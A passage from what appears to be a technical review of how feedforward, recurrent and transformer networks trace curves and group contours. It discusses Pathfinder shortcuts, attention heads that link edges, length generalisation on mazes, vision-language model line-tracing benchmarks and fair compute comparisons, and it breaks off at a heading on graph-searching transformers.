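CLIP showed the same pattern, and the decline appeared with three kinds of probe. Singal notes that some decline is expected, because nearby patches tend to have similar features. The probe was also 12 to 13 points worse at telling apart two objects of the same class than two objects of different classes. Matching the pairs for distance or object size did not remove this gap.

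Pathfinder has both difficulties, since the ends of a path can be far apart and the two main paths are objects of the same kind. A probe trained on photographs might link two nearby dashes from different paths more readily than the two ends of one path, though Singal did not test the probe on such images.

### Two strands that meet three times

Suppose two identical white strands run across an image, one above the other, and meet at three places. At each place they either cross or touch without crossing, all within a single patch. One mark is on the upper strand at the left edge, and another is on whichever strand is upper at the right edge. The viewer has to decide whether both marks are on the same strand.

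There are eight possible images, since each of the three meetings has two possible outcomes. The patches containing the marks look exactly alike, so their affinity is 1 if it depends only on their own pixels.

| Number of crossings | Number of images | Affinity between marked patches | Same strand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | No |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | No |

The affinity is the same in all eight images, but the answer is yes in four and no in four. Any rule based on this affinity would be right half the time, no better than guessing. Adding position information would not help, because the marks are in the same positions in every image.

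In later layers, a patch's features also include information from other patches, so the affinity between the marked patches could differ from image to image and even match the right answer every time. But changing any one of the three meetings from a touch to a crossing reverses the answer, so the earlier layers would have to combine information from all three, and high affinity would be the result of working out the connection.

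Spreading a mark through patches with high affinity is not enough either. Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2023), in *Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans*, built a model that does this with features from a pretrained transformer. It starts with the patch under the central dot and adds connected patches whose affinity is above a threshold. It then averages the affinities of all the patches marked so far, lowers the threshold and repeats, for up to 20 steps. The mark would pass from one strand to the other where they first meet, even if they only touch, so the model would answer "same" for all eight images.

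The number of steps this model took to reach the second dot only weakly predicted people's reaction times on the same 1,020 trials. The best correlation was 0.25, compared with about 0.12 for the better of two ResNet-50s. Like people, the model took longer when two dots on the same object were farther apart. Unlike people, it also took longer when dots on different objects were farther apart.

The transformer in this model runs once to supply the affinities, and a separate algorithm does the spreading, so the results don't show that a transformer spreads labels internally. In their 2026 study, Adeli and colleagues predicted reaction times with a trained classifier and no spreading. With DINOv3 features, the classifier reproduced the effect of distance for dots on the same object and avoided the mistake for dots on different objects. Unlike the spreading model, it was trained on people's reaction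 times from other trials. Even so, its success means a match with human reaction times is weak evidence that a network spreads labels.

### Heads that follow a curve

A rule for tracing the strands requires information about which pieces continue one another. Tartaglini and Lepori (2026), in *I Walk the Line*, looked for this information in seven pretrained 12-layer transformers. They first trained probes on images of two identical coloured blobs, so that colour and texture could not show which patches belonged together. The probes did better on whole blobs than on versions with rotated or shuffled patches. They still did far better than chance on the scrambled versions, so continuity was only one of the cues in the features.

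Next, Tartaglini and Lepori tested the attention heads one by one. They took a patch from the edge of a blob and slid its contents until the edge lined up with the edges in the neighbouring patches. They measured the attention from the neighbours to this patch and divided it by the attention when the patch's contents were rotated. A ratio of 8 means the head gave the patch eight times as much weight when the edge continued through it.

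Some heads had high ratios that peaked when the edges lined up, and most of these heads were in the first four layers. Largely the same heads did this for blobs, open curves and objects from photographs, with an average correlation of 0.66 between datasets. Such heads appeared whether the transformer was trained with DINO, CLIP, masked patches or object labels. Linking continuous edges thus seems to depend less on the training method than grouping whole objects does.

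To test whether these heads contribute to grouping, Tartaglini and Lepori replaced the outputs of the five most sensitive heads with their average values. In many of the networks, the probes then lost more accuracy on whole blobs than on scrambled ones. Doing the same to random heads often had a less selective effect. For their main comparison, though, they chose the layer in each network where the effect was most selective, which makes it look stronger than it would in a typical layer.

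These heads, which link a piece of edge to the next piece, are the closest match so far between self-attention and the horizontal connections in the visual cortex. To trace a strand or a Pathfinder curve, later layers would have to join many such links into a chain. Tartaglini and Lepori tested only the links between neighbouring patches.

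## Do successful networks trace the path or use shortcuts?

An attention head that links one piece of edge to the next could help with tracing, but a right answer on Pathfinder doesn't show that a network has joined such links into a chain. The positive and negative images might differ in some other way, and high accuracy is evidence of tracing only if no easier method would give the same answers. This is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its designers want to measure.

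### Cues in Pathfinder images

Positive and negative Pathfinder images differ only in where the circles are, so any shortcut must use the circles and the dashes near or between them. Linsley and colleagues' program guards against some of these shortcuts better than others.

| Cue | How it could give the answer | Control in the program |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the circles | Circles on one path can't be farther apart than the path is long | Partial: the main paths start near each other, but nothing makes the distances in positive and negative images match |
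| Direction of the dashes beside the circles | The two ends of a short, gently bending path tend to point in similar directions | None |
| Density of dashes | Crowded or empty areas might go with one answer | Good for the whole image (150 dashes with a minimum gap), none for the area between the circles |
| Limited stock of path shapes | A network could store the shapes | Good for 14 dashes, weak for 6 |

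The direction cue arises because the program favours small bends within a path, whereas the end dashes of two different paths are largely unrelated. Suppose the bends are independent and have a standard deviation of 20 degrees (an invented figure). Over the 5 bends of a 6-dash path, the direction would drift by about 20 × √5 = 45 degrees, which leaves a useful cue. Over the 13 bends of a 14-dash path, it would drift by about 72 degrees, which would remove almost all of the cue because a dash looks the same after half a turn.

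In the 2018 study, single-layer networks with ordinary filters took in at most 26 pixels at a time. They beat chance on 6-dash paths but not on longer ones, so local cues evidently give some information about the answer when paths are short. But these networks classified each image from the strongest response for each answer, so they couldn't compare circles that were far apart. Their failure on longer paths therefore doesn't rule out a cue based on distance or direction.

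### Closed and open contours

In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) designed a grouping task to be hard for feedforward networks. The task was to decide whether an image contained a closed shape. Each image had a main contour of three to nine straight segments, either closed or with a gap of 20 to 50 pixels at one corner. Between 10 and 25 distractors, each made of one or two segments, surrounded the contour.

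The task turned out to be easy. Funke and colleagues took a ResNet-50 that had learned to name objects and fine-tuned it on 14,000 of these images. It reached 99.95% accuracy. People who saw one closed and one open image, each for a tenth of a second, picked the closed one 88% of the time.

Funke and colleagues then tested the same ResNet-50, without further training, on 15 altered versions of the images. The network still did well when the contour had more segments, when there were no distractors, and when the contour was a smooth curve of moderate size. It fell almost to chance when the lines changed in width or colour, or when the curves were dashed. The researchers chose the best decision threshold for each version, so a badly placed threshold doesn't explain these failures.

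They also trained BagNet-33, a variant of ResNet-50 that takes in only 33-by-33-pixel patches and adds up the evidence from each. It can't follow a contour around the image, yet it reached almost 90%. The designers had missed a cue in the images. Every distractor segment was at least 32 pixels long, so a short segment with a free end nearly always came from an open main contour.

ResNet-50 probably did not depend on this cue. When Funke and colleagues gave the distractors short segments too, BagNet-33 failed and ResNet-50 still did well. What ResNet-50 used instead is unknown.

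Funke and colleagues paired each open-contour image with a closed-contour image that had the same distractors, but this did not prevent the problem. Opening a contour creates two free ends, which a network can detect locally. Pathfinder's second main path protects it from this cue.

The failures with new colours and widths are hard to interpret. A network trained only on thin black lines may not respond properly to a thick or white line, which would leave its later layers with nothing to group. People have seen lines of many colours and widths throughout their lives. Funke and colleagues tested people on only one of the 15 altered versions, the one with white lines, and they did as well as before.

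### Longer paths and larger mazes

Lengthening the path avoids this problem, because each dash looks just as it did in training. Length generalisation means succeeding on paths or problems longer than any in training. A network that relied on stored 14-dash shapes could make little use of them on a 24-dash path, but a rule for passing a mark from dash to dash would still apply.

Passing such a test is more informative than failing it. A network with just enough layers to pass a mark along 13 links could trace every 14-dash path and still fail at 24 dashes, because it would have too few layers.

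The LocRNN network of Veerabadran and colleagues, which handled longer paths than those it was trained on, avoids this limit by varying how many rounds it runs. After each round, it computes a score between 0 and 1 and adds it to a running total. It stops when the total is close to 1 and bases its answer on an average of its states, weighted by their scores. For example, with scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, it would stop after three rounds, and the third state would get 60% of the weight.

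LocRNN typically stopped after four to six rounds on 9-dash paths and took up to nine on 24-dash paths. The number of rounds grew more slowly than path length, so LocRNN can't have been moving one mark along one link per round. A convolutional GRU with the same stopping rule reached 74.1% on 24-dash paths, so the ability doesn't depend on LocRNN's particular circuit.

Mazes provide a similar test with stricter scoring. In *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues, 2021), the network is given an image of a maze with the start and end marked, and it has to mark the best route between them. A single wrong pixel makes the whole answer wrong, so guessing scores almost nothing.

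Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, trained recurrent networks on small mazes with 20 rounds of processing. These networks solved about half of the large mazes. With five more rounds and no further training, they solved more than 70%. Extra rounds would probably not help a network that relied on a memorised cue, so these networks had probably learned a procedure that needed more rounds to finish on large mazes.

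The recurrent networks also did better on large mazes than feedforward networks with the same effective depth, which counts a layer each time it runs. So reusing the same weights seems to have helped in itself.

Running a network for more rounds can make its result worse, as happened with the hGRU that lost its path by round 40. Bansal and colleagues addressed this problem in a 2022 follow-up. According to Veerabadran and colleagues, the follow-up kept the weight-shared ResNets and introduced a new training scheme.

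Veerabadran and colleagues trained their own networks on mazes of 9 by 9 and 15 by 15 squares. LocRNN solved 86.8% of 19-by-19 mazes but only 50.0% of 25-by-25 mazes. Their ordinary ResNet and their weight-shared ResNet solved none of these larger mazes. But Schwarzschild and colleagues had earlier succeeded with weight-shared ResNets that had 512 channels per layer, compared with 100 in the later study. The later ResNets may therefore have failed more because of their size or training than their design.

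None of these studies took a feedforward network that had solved 14-dash Pathfinder and tested it on longer paths. Kim and colleagues' ResNet-50 would be an obvious candidate for this test, but they trained and tested each network at a single path length.

Even perfect length generalisation would not show that a network follows the curve from one circle to the other, because it could instead erase the paths that don't connect them. In each round, it could remove every dash that has fewer than two linked neighbours, unless a circle marks that dash. This would erase the distractors and any long path with two unmarked ends, and shrink a path with one circle to the dash that the circle marks. Only a path with a circle at both ends would stay whole, so the network could answer "yes" if any linked dashes remained. Filling in dead ends solves a maze without loops in the same way. Erasing depends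 on the same links as tracing and works for any length, so it is not a shortcut, but the network never follows the path from one circle to the other.

### Local glimpses and whole images

*On Locality and Length Generalization in Visual Reasoning* reports that recurrence was not enough when a network had access to the whole image. In one task, the network has to follow arrows between switches while keeping a count modulo 3. Each unpressed switch moves the count by one, upward at first, and each pressed switch reverses the direction. Starting from 0, the sequence unpressed, unpressed, pressed, unpressed gives 1, 2, 2, 1. Another task asks whether the number of pressed switches is odd or even. Training images had 2 to 10 switches, and test images had up to 20.

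The successful network received a small, sharp glimpse of the image and a wider, blurred one, updated its state, and chose where to move next. On the odd-or-even task, the researchers compared it with two networks that had the same recurrent core. One received the whole sharp image at every step, and the other received the whole image plus the small glimpses. All three did about equally well with as many switches as they had seen in training, but only the network without the whole image still did well with more. This is probably because seeing all the switches at once lets a network learn a pattern that works for up to 10 switches but not beyond.

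The network with glimpses had a lot of help. It learned by copying the moves of a program that knew the correct route, and it also had to report the setting of each switch along the way. It was also not better at every task. A fine-tuned vision-language model that saw the whole image did much better at finding a target letter when there were more distractors than in training.

These tasks test state tracking (keeping a running result up to date), not curve tracing. Pathfinder involves no counting, and the difficulty is staying on the right path. LocRNN also received the whole image in every round and still handled longer paths. However, its connections are local, so in each round a unit draws only on its neighbours. Restricting the connections may have some of the same effect as restricting the view.

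### Multimodal models on line tracing

Vision-language models have a loop even when their image encoder is feedforward, because each token they write becomes part of the input for the next. A model that lists the dots along a wire can therefore trace one dot at a time. Written reasoning gives it more steps, and image tools let it mark the picture and look again. Its scores on path-tracing tests are therefore weak evidence of what a single feedforward pass can do.

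In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (May 2026, later revised), models listed eight coloured dots along a spiral. The spiral was always the same length, but its turns were closer together in some images. The models in this table answered without written reasoning, while people had up to 20 seconds per image.

| | Loosely wound spiral | Tightly wound spiral |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0% | 48.3% |
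| GPT-5.4 | 94.7% | 20.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 8.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.7% | 0.0% |

On the tight spirals, the typical error for most of the models, though not Gemini, was to jump to the dot on the next turn outwards. Written reasoning raised GPT-5.4's accuracy there by 55.5 percentage points but helped most other models only a little.

GPT-5.4 also seems to have changed its method depending on how tight the spiral was. In its written reasoning, it followed loose spirals from dot to dot along the line, but divided tight ones into rings and worked out how the rings joined. If that reasoning reflects how it reached its answers, much of the gain came from knowing how spirals are built, which wouldn't help with an irregular curve. Telling the models exactly how to trace made little difference.

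*TraversalBench* (Petrova, Chen and Soljačić, April 2026) tested whether models could list the markers along irregular lines that often crossed themselves. The models had to give the list without any explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro, set to a low level of internal reasoning, got 82.3% of the lists entirely right, GPT-5.4 got 78.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 got 12.8%. Letting Gemini choose how long to reason more than doubled its reasoning but did not improve its accuracy, which was 81.4%.

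On 480 hard images, GPT-5.4 scored 47.3% without reasoning, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 57.5% with reasoning. The Pro model returned an answer for only 60.4% of the images, but 95.2% of those answers were right.

The errors suggest that the better models follow the line. Their accuracy held fairly steady up to the first crossing, then dropped sharply. The drop was larger than at the same place in the list for lines that never crossed. If the models were predicting the order from the general layout, their accuracy should not drop specifically at crossings.

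In *Visual Scaffolding* (October 2026), Shao, Zhang and colleagues tested models on images of three to seven crossing curves with labelled ends. GPT-5.5 scored 68.9% overall, but its score fell from 86.7% with three curves to 50.0% with six or seven. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 57.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 33.1%. OpenAI's older o3, which Shao and colleagues grouped with models that use image tools, scored 10.3%.

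A small Qwen model did best, scoring 72.5%. Shao and colleagues had trained it on 40,000 worked examples to add features from a chosen part of the image during its written reasoning. This gives the model an explicit loop through the image, but it was also trained on the task, so its lead over GPT-5.5 doesn't show how much the loop contributed.

In *Visual Marking as a Native Reasoning Capability for Multimodal LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated finding the line from answering the question. Their model first predicts, in a single forward pass, which parts of the image the line covers. A small network turns this prediction into marks, and the model then reads the image and the marks together. Without the marks, accuracy fell to about the level of a model that had never used them. With perfect marks, accuracy on line tracing rose to 99.8%, so the model's errors with its own marks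 must come mostly from the first pass, where any tracing also has to happen.

Other systems use an image generator to trace paths. *Reasoning with Image Generation* (2026) describes a strategy that a Qwen model generated for matching numbers to letters along dashed lines. For each number, the system requests a new picture with that path drawn as a thick coloured line and the others faded, then reads off the letter. The accuracy of the answer depends on the generated picture. In *TRACE* (2026), Nano Banana Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 had to recolour each cable in photographs of tangled cables that were all the same colour. Both often lost parts of cables or added new ones.

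Colour makes the task easier for models too. *Where To Look?* (2026) reports that a vision-language model did better on string puzzles when each string had its own colour than when the same layouts were drawn in a single colour. With one colour, it could fail even with only two strings.

### A better test

People also take shortcuts on easy displays, as Ullman's viewers did with colour. Funke and colleagues' observers may have relied on free ends, as BagNet-33 did. Taking a shortcut on an easy image therefore doesn't make a network unlike a person. The difference appears when the shortcut fails, because people can then trace the path instead.

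A valid test would have to make that fallback necessary and check for it in several ways:

- Each drawing would appear twice, with one circle moved from the marked path to the other path. The distance between the circles and the directions of the dashes beside them would have the same distribution in both versions.
- A network limited to small patches, like BagNet-33, would have to score at chance.
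- Some images would have a break in the middle of the marked path, too wide for good continuation to bridge. The answer should then change to "no", while a similar break in a distractor should change nothing. Doshi and colleagues' sideways shift of contour patches did a similar job for detection.
- The test paths would be longer than those in training. Recurrent networks could run for extra rounds, and feedforward networks would have more layers than the training paths require, so that a failure could not simply mean too few steps.
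- People would judge the same images, with enough time to trace the longest paths. Agreement between their errors and a network's would then be more informative than it was under Kim and colleagues' time limit.

Breaking the path is the most direct of these checks, and it needs no new training. Anyone with a trained ResNet-50 and the Pathfinder program could cut each link of a 14-dash path in turn and see whether a cut in the middle affects the network's answer as much as one beside a circle.

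## What makes a comparison between feedforward and recurrent networks fair?

Two networks may trace paths equally well but require different resources. Parameters take up memory. Multiply-adds, in which a network multiplies an input by a weight and adds the result to a running total, take time and energy. Computational depth limits how quickly a network can produce an output, because each nonlinear step can't start until the previous one finishes. The resources used in training depend on how many images there are, how often the network goes through them and how many settings the researchers try.

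A feedforward network can't match a recurrent network in both parameter count and computation, because the recurrent network reuses the same weights in every round. A feedforward network with separate weights for each layer needs more parameters to do the same computation.

In the 2018 study by Linsley and colleagues, the hGRU did about 25 times as much computation as single-layer feedforward networks with about the same number of parameters. One of these networks, with 25 input channels and 16 filters, each 15 pixels wide, had 90,000 weights. The computation differed because a feedforward layer applies its weights once at each location, while the hGRU applies its horizontal connections 16 times. The hGRU also took 24 nonlinear steps in a row, three in each of eight rounds, while the feedforward layer took one.

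### The costs of the hGRU and ResNet-152

By number of parameters, ResNet-152 looks extravagant beside the hGRU. Counting multiply-adds reverses the order. Linsley and colleagues did not report this count, but it follows from the size of the hGRU's horizontal connections:

- 15 × 15 × 25 × 25 = 140,625 weights
- 140,625 weights × 150 × 150 locations = about 3.16 billion multiply-adds
- 3.16 billion × 2 uses per round × 8 rounds = about 51 billion multiply-adds

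The calculation assumes that the hGRU processes images at full resolution, because Linsley and colleagues describe no step that shrinks them first. The symmetry between channels reduces the number of different weights but not the number of multiplications.

ResNet-152 has about 60 million parameters. It uses about 11 billion multiply-adds for an image of its usual width, 224 pixels, or about 5 billion when scaled down to the size of a Pathfinder image.

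| | hGRU, eight rounds | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | About 76,000 | About 60 million |
| Multiply-adds per image | About 51 billion | About 5 billion |
| Nonlinear steps in a row | About 24 | About 150 |
| Passes through 900,000 training images | 2 | 4 |
| Multiply-adds over all training images, forward pass only | About 92 quadrillion | About 18 quadrillion |

The hGRU has roughly 800 times fewer parameters by this count (Linsley and colleagues report nearly 1,000), but it does ten times as much computation per image. Its training took about five times as much computation, even with half as many passes through the images. It may not be ten times slower, because its steps are fewer and larger, which suits hardware that does many multiplications at once.

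The two networks differ so much because the hGRU uses each weight far more often. It uses each of its horizontal weights 360,000 times per image, 16 times at each of 22,500 locations. ResNet-152 uses each weight about 80 times on average, because it shrinks the image early and keeps most of its parameters in layers that cover only a few locations. Much of the gap therefore comes from the number of locations rather than from recurrence. Running the same hGRU on an image of half the width and height would cut its computation to a quarter without changing its parameters.

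Giving the hGRU separate weights for each of its eight rounds would do little to close the parameter gap with ResNet-152. It would then have about 585,000 horizontal weights, or one hundredth of ResNet-152's total. Also separating the weights for the inhibition and excitation stages, and dropping the symmetry between channels, would raise that to 2.25 million, still less than 4% of ResNet-152's total.

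One of the small feedforward networks from 2018, the five-layer network with the widest filters, does much better on this accounting. If each of its layers had nine filters, it had about 220,000 weights, three times as many as the hGRU, but needed about 5 billion multiply-adds, a tenth of the hGRU's computation.

### Separate weights for every round

Linsley, Ashok and colleagues tested weight sharing more directly. They made a feedforward version of the six-round hGRU by giving each round its own weights, then trained both versions with the same learning rate for 20 passes through 200,000 images.

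Each network's score was the number of pixels in both the predicted and the correct path, divided by the number in either. If the correct path covers 100 pixels and a network highlights 100 pixels, 88 of them correctly, it scores 88/112, or 0.79. The feedforward version scored close to that, at 0.78. The hGRU scored 0.98, which corresponds to highlighting 99 of the 100 pixels correctly.

The result suggests that sharing weights helps a network learn to trace. Every stretch of a path requires the same operation, so a network with shared weights has to learn it only once.

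However, the feedforward version may have differed from the hGRU in more than its weights. Linsley, Ashok and colleagues say it had three times as many parameters as the hGRU, but giving each of the six full rounds its own weights should require about six times as many. They also call it a six-layer convolutional network. A plain network with one 15-pixel kernel per layer would have six kernels, three times as many as the two in this version of the hGRU. If they trained this plain network, it lacked the hGRU's gates and could pass information only 42 pixels instead of 84. It might then have failed on long paths because information could not travel from one end to the other.

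Other recurrent networks in the same study did little better than this feedforward one. A convolutional LSTM, trained the same way for six rounds, scored 0.81. The hGRU scored only 0.50 to 0.71 when trained with a memory-saving method that assumes the network will settle into a steady state. So the choice of circuit and training method mattered at least as much as whether the network shared its weights.

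The study also shows that a recurrent network can use fewer parameters if it runs for more rounds. An hGRU with kernels 3 pixels wide, trained for 300 rounds with the stabilising penalty, did nearly as well on 14-dash paths as the six-round network with 15-pixel kernels. Its kernels had one twenty-fifth as many weights, but it ran for 50 times as many rounds and did about twice as many multiply-adds. The smaller network would suit a device with little memory if a slower answer were acceptable.

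### Equal parameters and equal computation

*Recurrent neural networks can explain flexible trading of speed and accuracy* (Spoerer, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2020) compared one recurrent network with several feedforward versions of it. The task was naming objects in photographs, so the results are more relevant to how to match networks than to visual grouping. The recurrent network was a plain feedforward network with added connections within each layer. Since these connections add parameters, the researchers also enlarged the feedforward network in three ways. They trained every network on two collections of photographs, ImageNet and ecoset.

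| Network | Parameters | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on ecoset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward, original size | 11.0 million | 58.42% | 64.25% |
| Feedforward, larger kernels | 39.8 million | 56.46% | 62.81% |
| Feedforward, more filters | 40.0 million | 60.34% | 66.54% |
| Feedforward, more layers | 28.9 million | 62.68% | 68.36% |
| Recurrent | 28.9 million | 64.37% | 69.98% |

The recurrent network beat the best feedforward network of the same size by more than 1.5 percentage points. It beat the feedforward network with larger kernels by about 7 points, although that network had more parameters. The size of the advantage therefore depends on how the researchers used the feedforward network's extra parameters, and adding layers worked best.

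To compare the networks at equal computation, Spoerer and colleagues let the recurrent one stop as soon as it was confident. They measured its uncertainty by the entropy of its answer,

H = −Σ p log p,

where p is the probability it gives to each category. With two equally likely categories and logarithms to base 2, the entropy is 1. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.47, and if one category is certain, it is 0. The network stopped when its entropy fell below a chosen threshold. A strict threshold made it run longer and raised its accuracy.

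When the average computation per image was about the same, the recurrent network's advantage disappeared. Its accuracy was within 0.4 points of both the deeper feedforward network and the one with more filters, and 0.7 points below the original feedforward network on ImageNet. Given more time, it could do better than all of them.

Matching the networks on average computation per image helps the recurrent network, because it can run for fewer rounds on easy images and more on hard ones. When it had to run for the same number of rounds on every image, it was somewhat less accurate than the deeper feedforward network that used a similar amount of computation. This may be partly because Spoerer and colleagues trained it to give a good answer after every round, not only the last.

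They also trained a feedforward network that carried out the same sequence of operations as the recurrent one but had separate weights for each round. This network had 212.7 million parameters, more than seven times as many as the recurrent one, and was more accurate. Linsley, Ashok and colleagues found the opposite for path tracing. Reusing the same weights may suit path tracing better than it suits naming objects, but the two studies differed in too many other ways to be sure.

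The larger network was a worse model of human reaction times, though. Spoerer and colleagues timed 20 people as they judged whether each of 96 pictures showed something animate. They then added readouts at several stages of each network and used the stage of the first confident readout as the network's reaction time. The recurrent network trained on ecoset predicted human reaction times better than any of the feedforward networks, including the larger one, which matched its computation and was more accurate because it had separate weights.

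### Contours and objects in photographs

The contour study closest to path tracing gave a result less favourable to recurrence. In *Modeling the Role of Contour Integration in Visual Inference*, Khan, Wong and Tripp placed a model of the contour circuits in the primary visual cortex inside a larger network. They compared it with a non-recurrent control network with the same number of parameters.

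After being trained to find contours among random edges, the model closely resembled the brain in its behaviour, responses and horizontal connections. It was also trained on photographs, where one task was to decide whether two points lay on the same contour. The control did worse than the model on the random edges, but as well or better on the photographs.

A recurrent network normally does more computation than a feedforward network with the same number of parameters, so matching parameters should have favoured the recurrent model. This makes the feedforward control's success more telling. The most likely explanation is that contours in photographs come with differences in colour, texture and brightness, which a network can compare at the two points, much as Ullman's viewers did with coloured curves.

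The recurrent model's neurons were each either excitatory or inhibitory, as in the brain. When Khan and colleagues removed that restriction, however, the modified model did best on all the tasks. The control had therefore beaten a recurrent circuit held back by a restriction that serves to make it realistic.

Linsley, Ashok and colleagues found that recurrence improved a large system that labels every pixel of a photograph with the kind of thing it shows and separates individual objects, such as two people standing together. They replaced a four-layer feedforward part of the system with an hGRU and left the rest unchanged. With the hGRU running for 20 rounds, the score rose from 39.4 to 41.63 out of 100, and the new system had almost 800,000 fewer parameters.

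However, it took about twice as long to train and used 12 gigabytes of memory instead of 9. Two rounds produced most of the improvement, with a score of 41.45. Running 20 rounds raised the score by less than 0.2 points, although the researchers used a different training method for the longer run.

### Which costs to match

To test which network learns from less data, both should be trained on the same images and tuned equally thoroughly. They don't need the same number of parameters. *Going in circles is the way forward* suggests that smaller networks might need less data, but it also points out that feedforward networks with huge numbers of parameters often generalise surprisingly well. Comparing parameter counts therefore can't replace testing the networks directly with fewer images.

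A fair comparison should also include earlier training. A network that had already learned from about five billion images, like the best ones in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, would have had a lot of training even if its fine-tuning was short.

Zhang, Rockwell and colleagues (2021), in *Recurrent networks improve neural response prediction*, dealt with tuning by comparing networks across many settings instead of picking the best run of each. Their networks predicted how neurons in the early visual cortex of monkeys would respond to photographs. For each of three sets of recordings, they trained at least 288 feedforward networks and compared each with 24 recurrent versions. They varied the number of layers and channels, the activation function and the amount of training data, and counted each recurrent layer as two feedforward layers.

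The best kinds of recurrent network did consistently better, and their advantage grew when there was less training data. For neurons recorded while monkeys looked at large images for half a second, the gain was 5% with all the training data, 6% with half and 11% with a quarter. The gain was small for neurons recorded with small images that appeared briefly.

This is good evidence that recurrence can make up for a shortage of data. This finding might not fully apply to path tracing, because the networks had to predict responses from a recurrent brain. The way the answer was read out also mattered, since networks that used only the last round got worse as the number of rounds grew, while the best ones averaged over rounds.

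A comparison meant to explain brains should match the networks on neurons, connections, energy and time. *Going in circles is the way forward* counts a network as realistic for neuroscience only if it fits in the brain of the animal it models and needs no more layers or steps than that animal can manage. Unrolling a recurrent network into a feedforward one can break this rule, because each step then needs its own connections.

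The number of parameters is a poor guide to how much space a network would need in a brain, because a weight used at every location in the image is counted only once, and neurons can't share synapses that way. If every link in the hGRU needed its own connection, the inhibition and excitation stages would each need about 3.16 billion connections, or 6.3 billion together, regardless of how many rounds they ran. A feedforward copy of all eight rounds would need 51 billion. ResNet-152 would need about 5 billion, one for each multiply-add.

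Recurrence would therefore reduce the number of connections by a factor of eight compared with building a separate copy of the circuit for each round, but the hGRU would still need slightly more connections than ResNet-152. The hGRU's advantage as a model of the brain has more to do with time than with the number of connections, because its 24 sequential steps fit into a quick glance much more easily than ResNet-152's 150.

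None of this matching is needed to show that a feedforward network can do a task. Doshi and colleagues showed this for contour detection with a trained AlexNet, and Kim and colleagues showed it for 14-dash Pathfinder with a ResNet-50. A failure is much harder to interpret, as ResNet-50's earlier failure on 14-dash Pathfinder shows.

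## Do deep feedforward networks spread labels layer by layer?

ResNet-50 can solve 14-dash Pathfinder, but how it does so is unknown. Each of its layers might pass a mark a little farther along the curve, as each round of a recurrent network can. No published study appears to have tested this inside a feedforward network trained on Pathfinder or maze images. The closest evidence comes from transformers that search graphs given as lists of links, and they have learned more than one method.

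### What each method predicts

Suppose an image contains one white circle. For each dash i on the circle's path, let d(i) be the number of links between that dash and the dash beside the circle. Let ℓ(i) be the first layer at which the features at dash i show that it is on the marked path. If the network spreads a label, then

ℓ(i) ≈ ℓ0 + d(i) / k

where ℓ0 is the number of layers it takes to find the dashes and their links, and k is the number of links the mark crosses per layer. The straight-line distance to the circle doesn't appear in the formula. If a path doubles back like a hairpin, its far end may lie close to the circle but should still receive the mark late.

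If the network instead joins known connections into ones twice as long, ℓ(i) grows with the logarithm of d(i). If it matches templates, a dash gets the mark once a single unit's window covers the whole stretch between the dash and the circle. A tightly coiled stretch would then get the mark earlier than a straight one with the same number of dashes.

The table compares the methods in their simplest form, counting layers after ℓ0. Spreading crosses one link per layer, and each round of doubling takes one layer.

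| | Label spreading | Doubling | Template matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer at which dashes 2, 4, 8 and 13 links away get the mark | 2, 4, 8 and 13 | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Depends on the space the stretch takes up |
| Reach after removing one layer from a network with just enough for 13 links | 12 links | 8 links | Depends on the templates lost |
| Paths with unfamiliar shapes | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

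It may be harder to tell whether a real network uses spreading or doubling. If spreading crosses two links per layer and each round of doubling takes two layers, a 13-link path takes 7 layers by spreading and 8 by doubling. A 50-link path would take 25 layers by spreading and 12 by doubling. The original Pathfinder paths may therefore be too short for a clear test.

### Four tests

The simplest test is to train a linear probe at every layer to estimate whether a dash is on the marked path. The probe should receive only the features at that dash, because with features from the rest of the image it might do some of the tracing itself. Hairpin paths would separate distance along the curve from straight-line distance, as Ullman's displays did for people.

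ResNet-50 is awkward to probe because it shrinks its feature maps to one thirty-second of the image's width. A 150-pixel image becomes a grid of about five by five locations, each covering several dashes. The maze-solving ResNets in *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* would be easier to probe, since they keep the image at full resolution.

A second test is to cut the path halfway. Label spreading predicts that the dashes before the cut will get the mark at the usual layers and the dashes beyond it will never get the mark. Doubling predicts the same final result, but the probe's output for a dash 13 links away should change at layer 4 instead of layer 13.

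Probes show only that a layer contains some information, and later layers may not use it. Activation patching tests whether they do, by copying features from one run of the network into another. An experimenter could use two images that are identical except that the circle is on a different path. Suppose the network spreads the mark one link per layer, and the experimenter replaces the features of the dash seven links from the circle with their unmarked version:

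- At layer 3, this changes nothing, because the mark has not arrived.
- At layer 7, it delays the mark by one layer. The dash before still carries the mark and passes it on again.
- At layer 10, it has no effect on the far end, because the mark has already moved on.

The reverse patch, copying a marked dash's features onto a dash of the unmarked path, would be even more informative. The mark should then spread from that dash in both directions.

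The fourth test removes blocks from a residual network, which can still run when one is missing. If 13 blocks each spread the mark by one link, removing one should make the network fail on 14-dash paths, which have 13 links, but not on 9-dash paths, which have 8. It should start failing on 9-dash paths at the sixth removal. A network with spare blocks might perform just as well at first. If the network fails on every path length at once, the test is inconclusive, because the later blocks may be unable to handle the altered input.

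### The pictures from recurrent networks

Kim and colleagues have published the closest thing to such a test on Pathfinder, but only for a recurrent network, the H-CNN. Using images with one circle, they showed how activity along the path changed from round to round. The changes fit what label spreading predicts.

The researchers call these pictures a proxy, since they show where activity changes but not what the changes represent. The pictures also seem to come from versions of the network trained on 40,000 images to pick out every pixel of the marked path. The usual yes-or-no task requires only the right answer about two circles, so the pictures may show more complete labelling than networks trained on that task produce. There are no matching pictures for ResNet-50 or ResNet-152.

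### Transformers that search graphs

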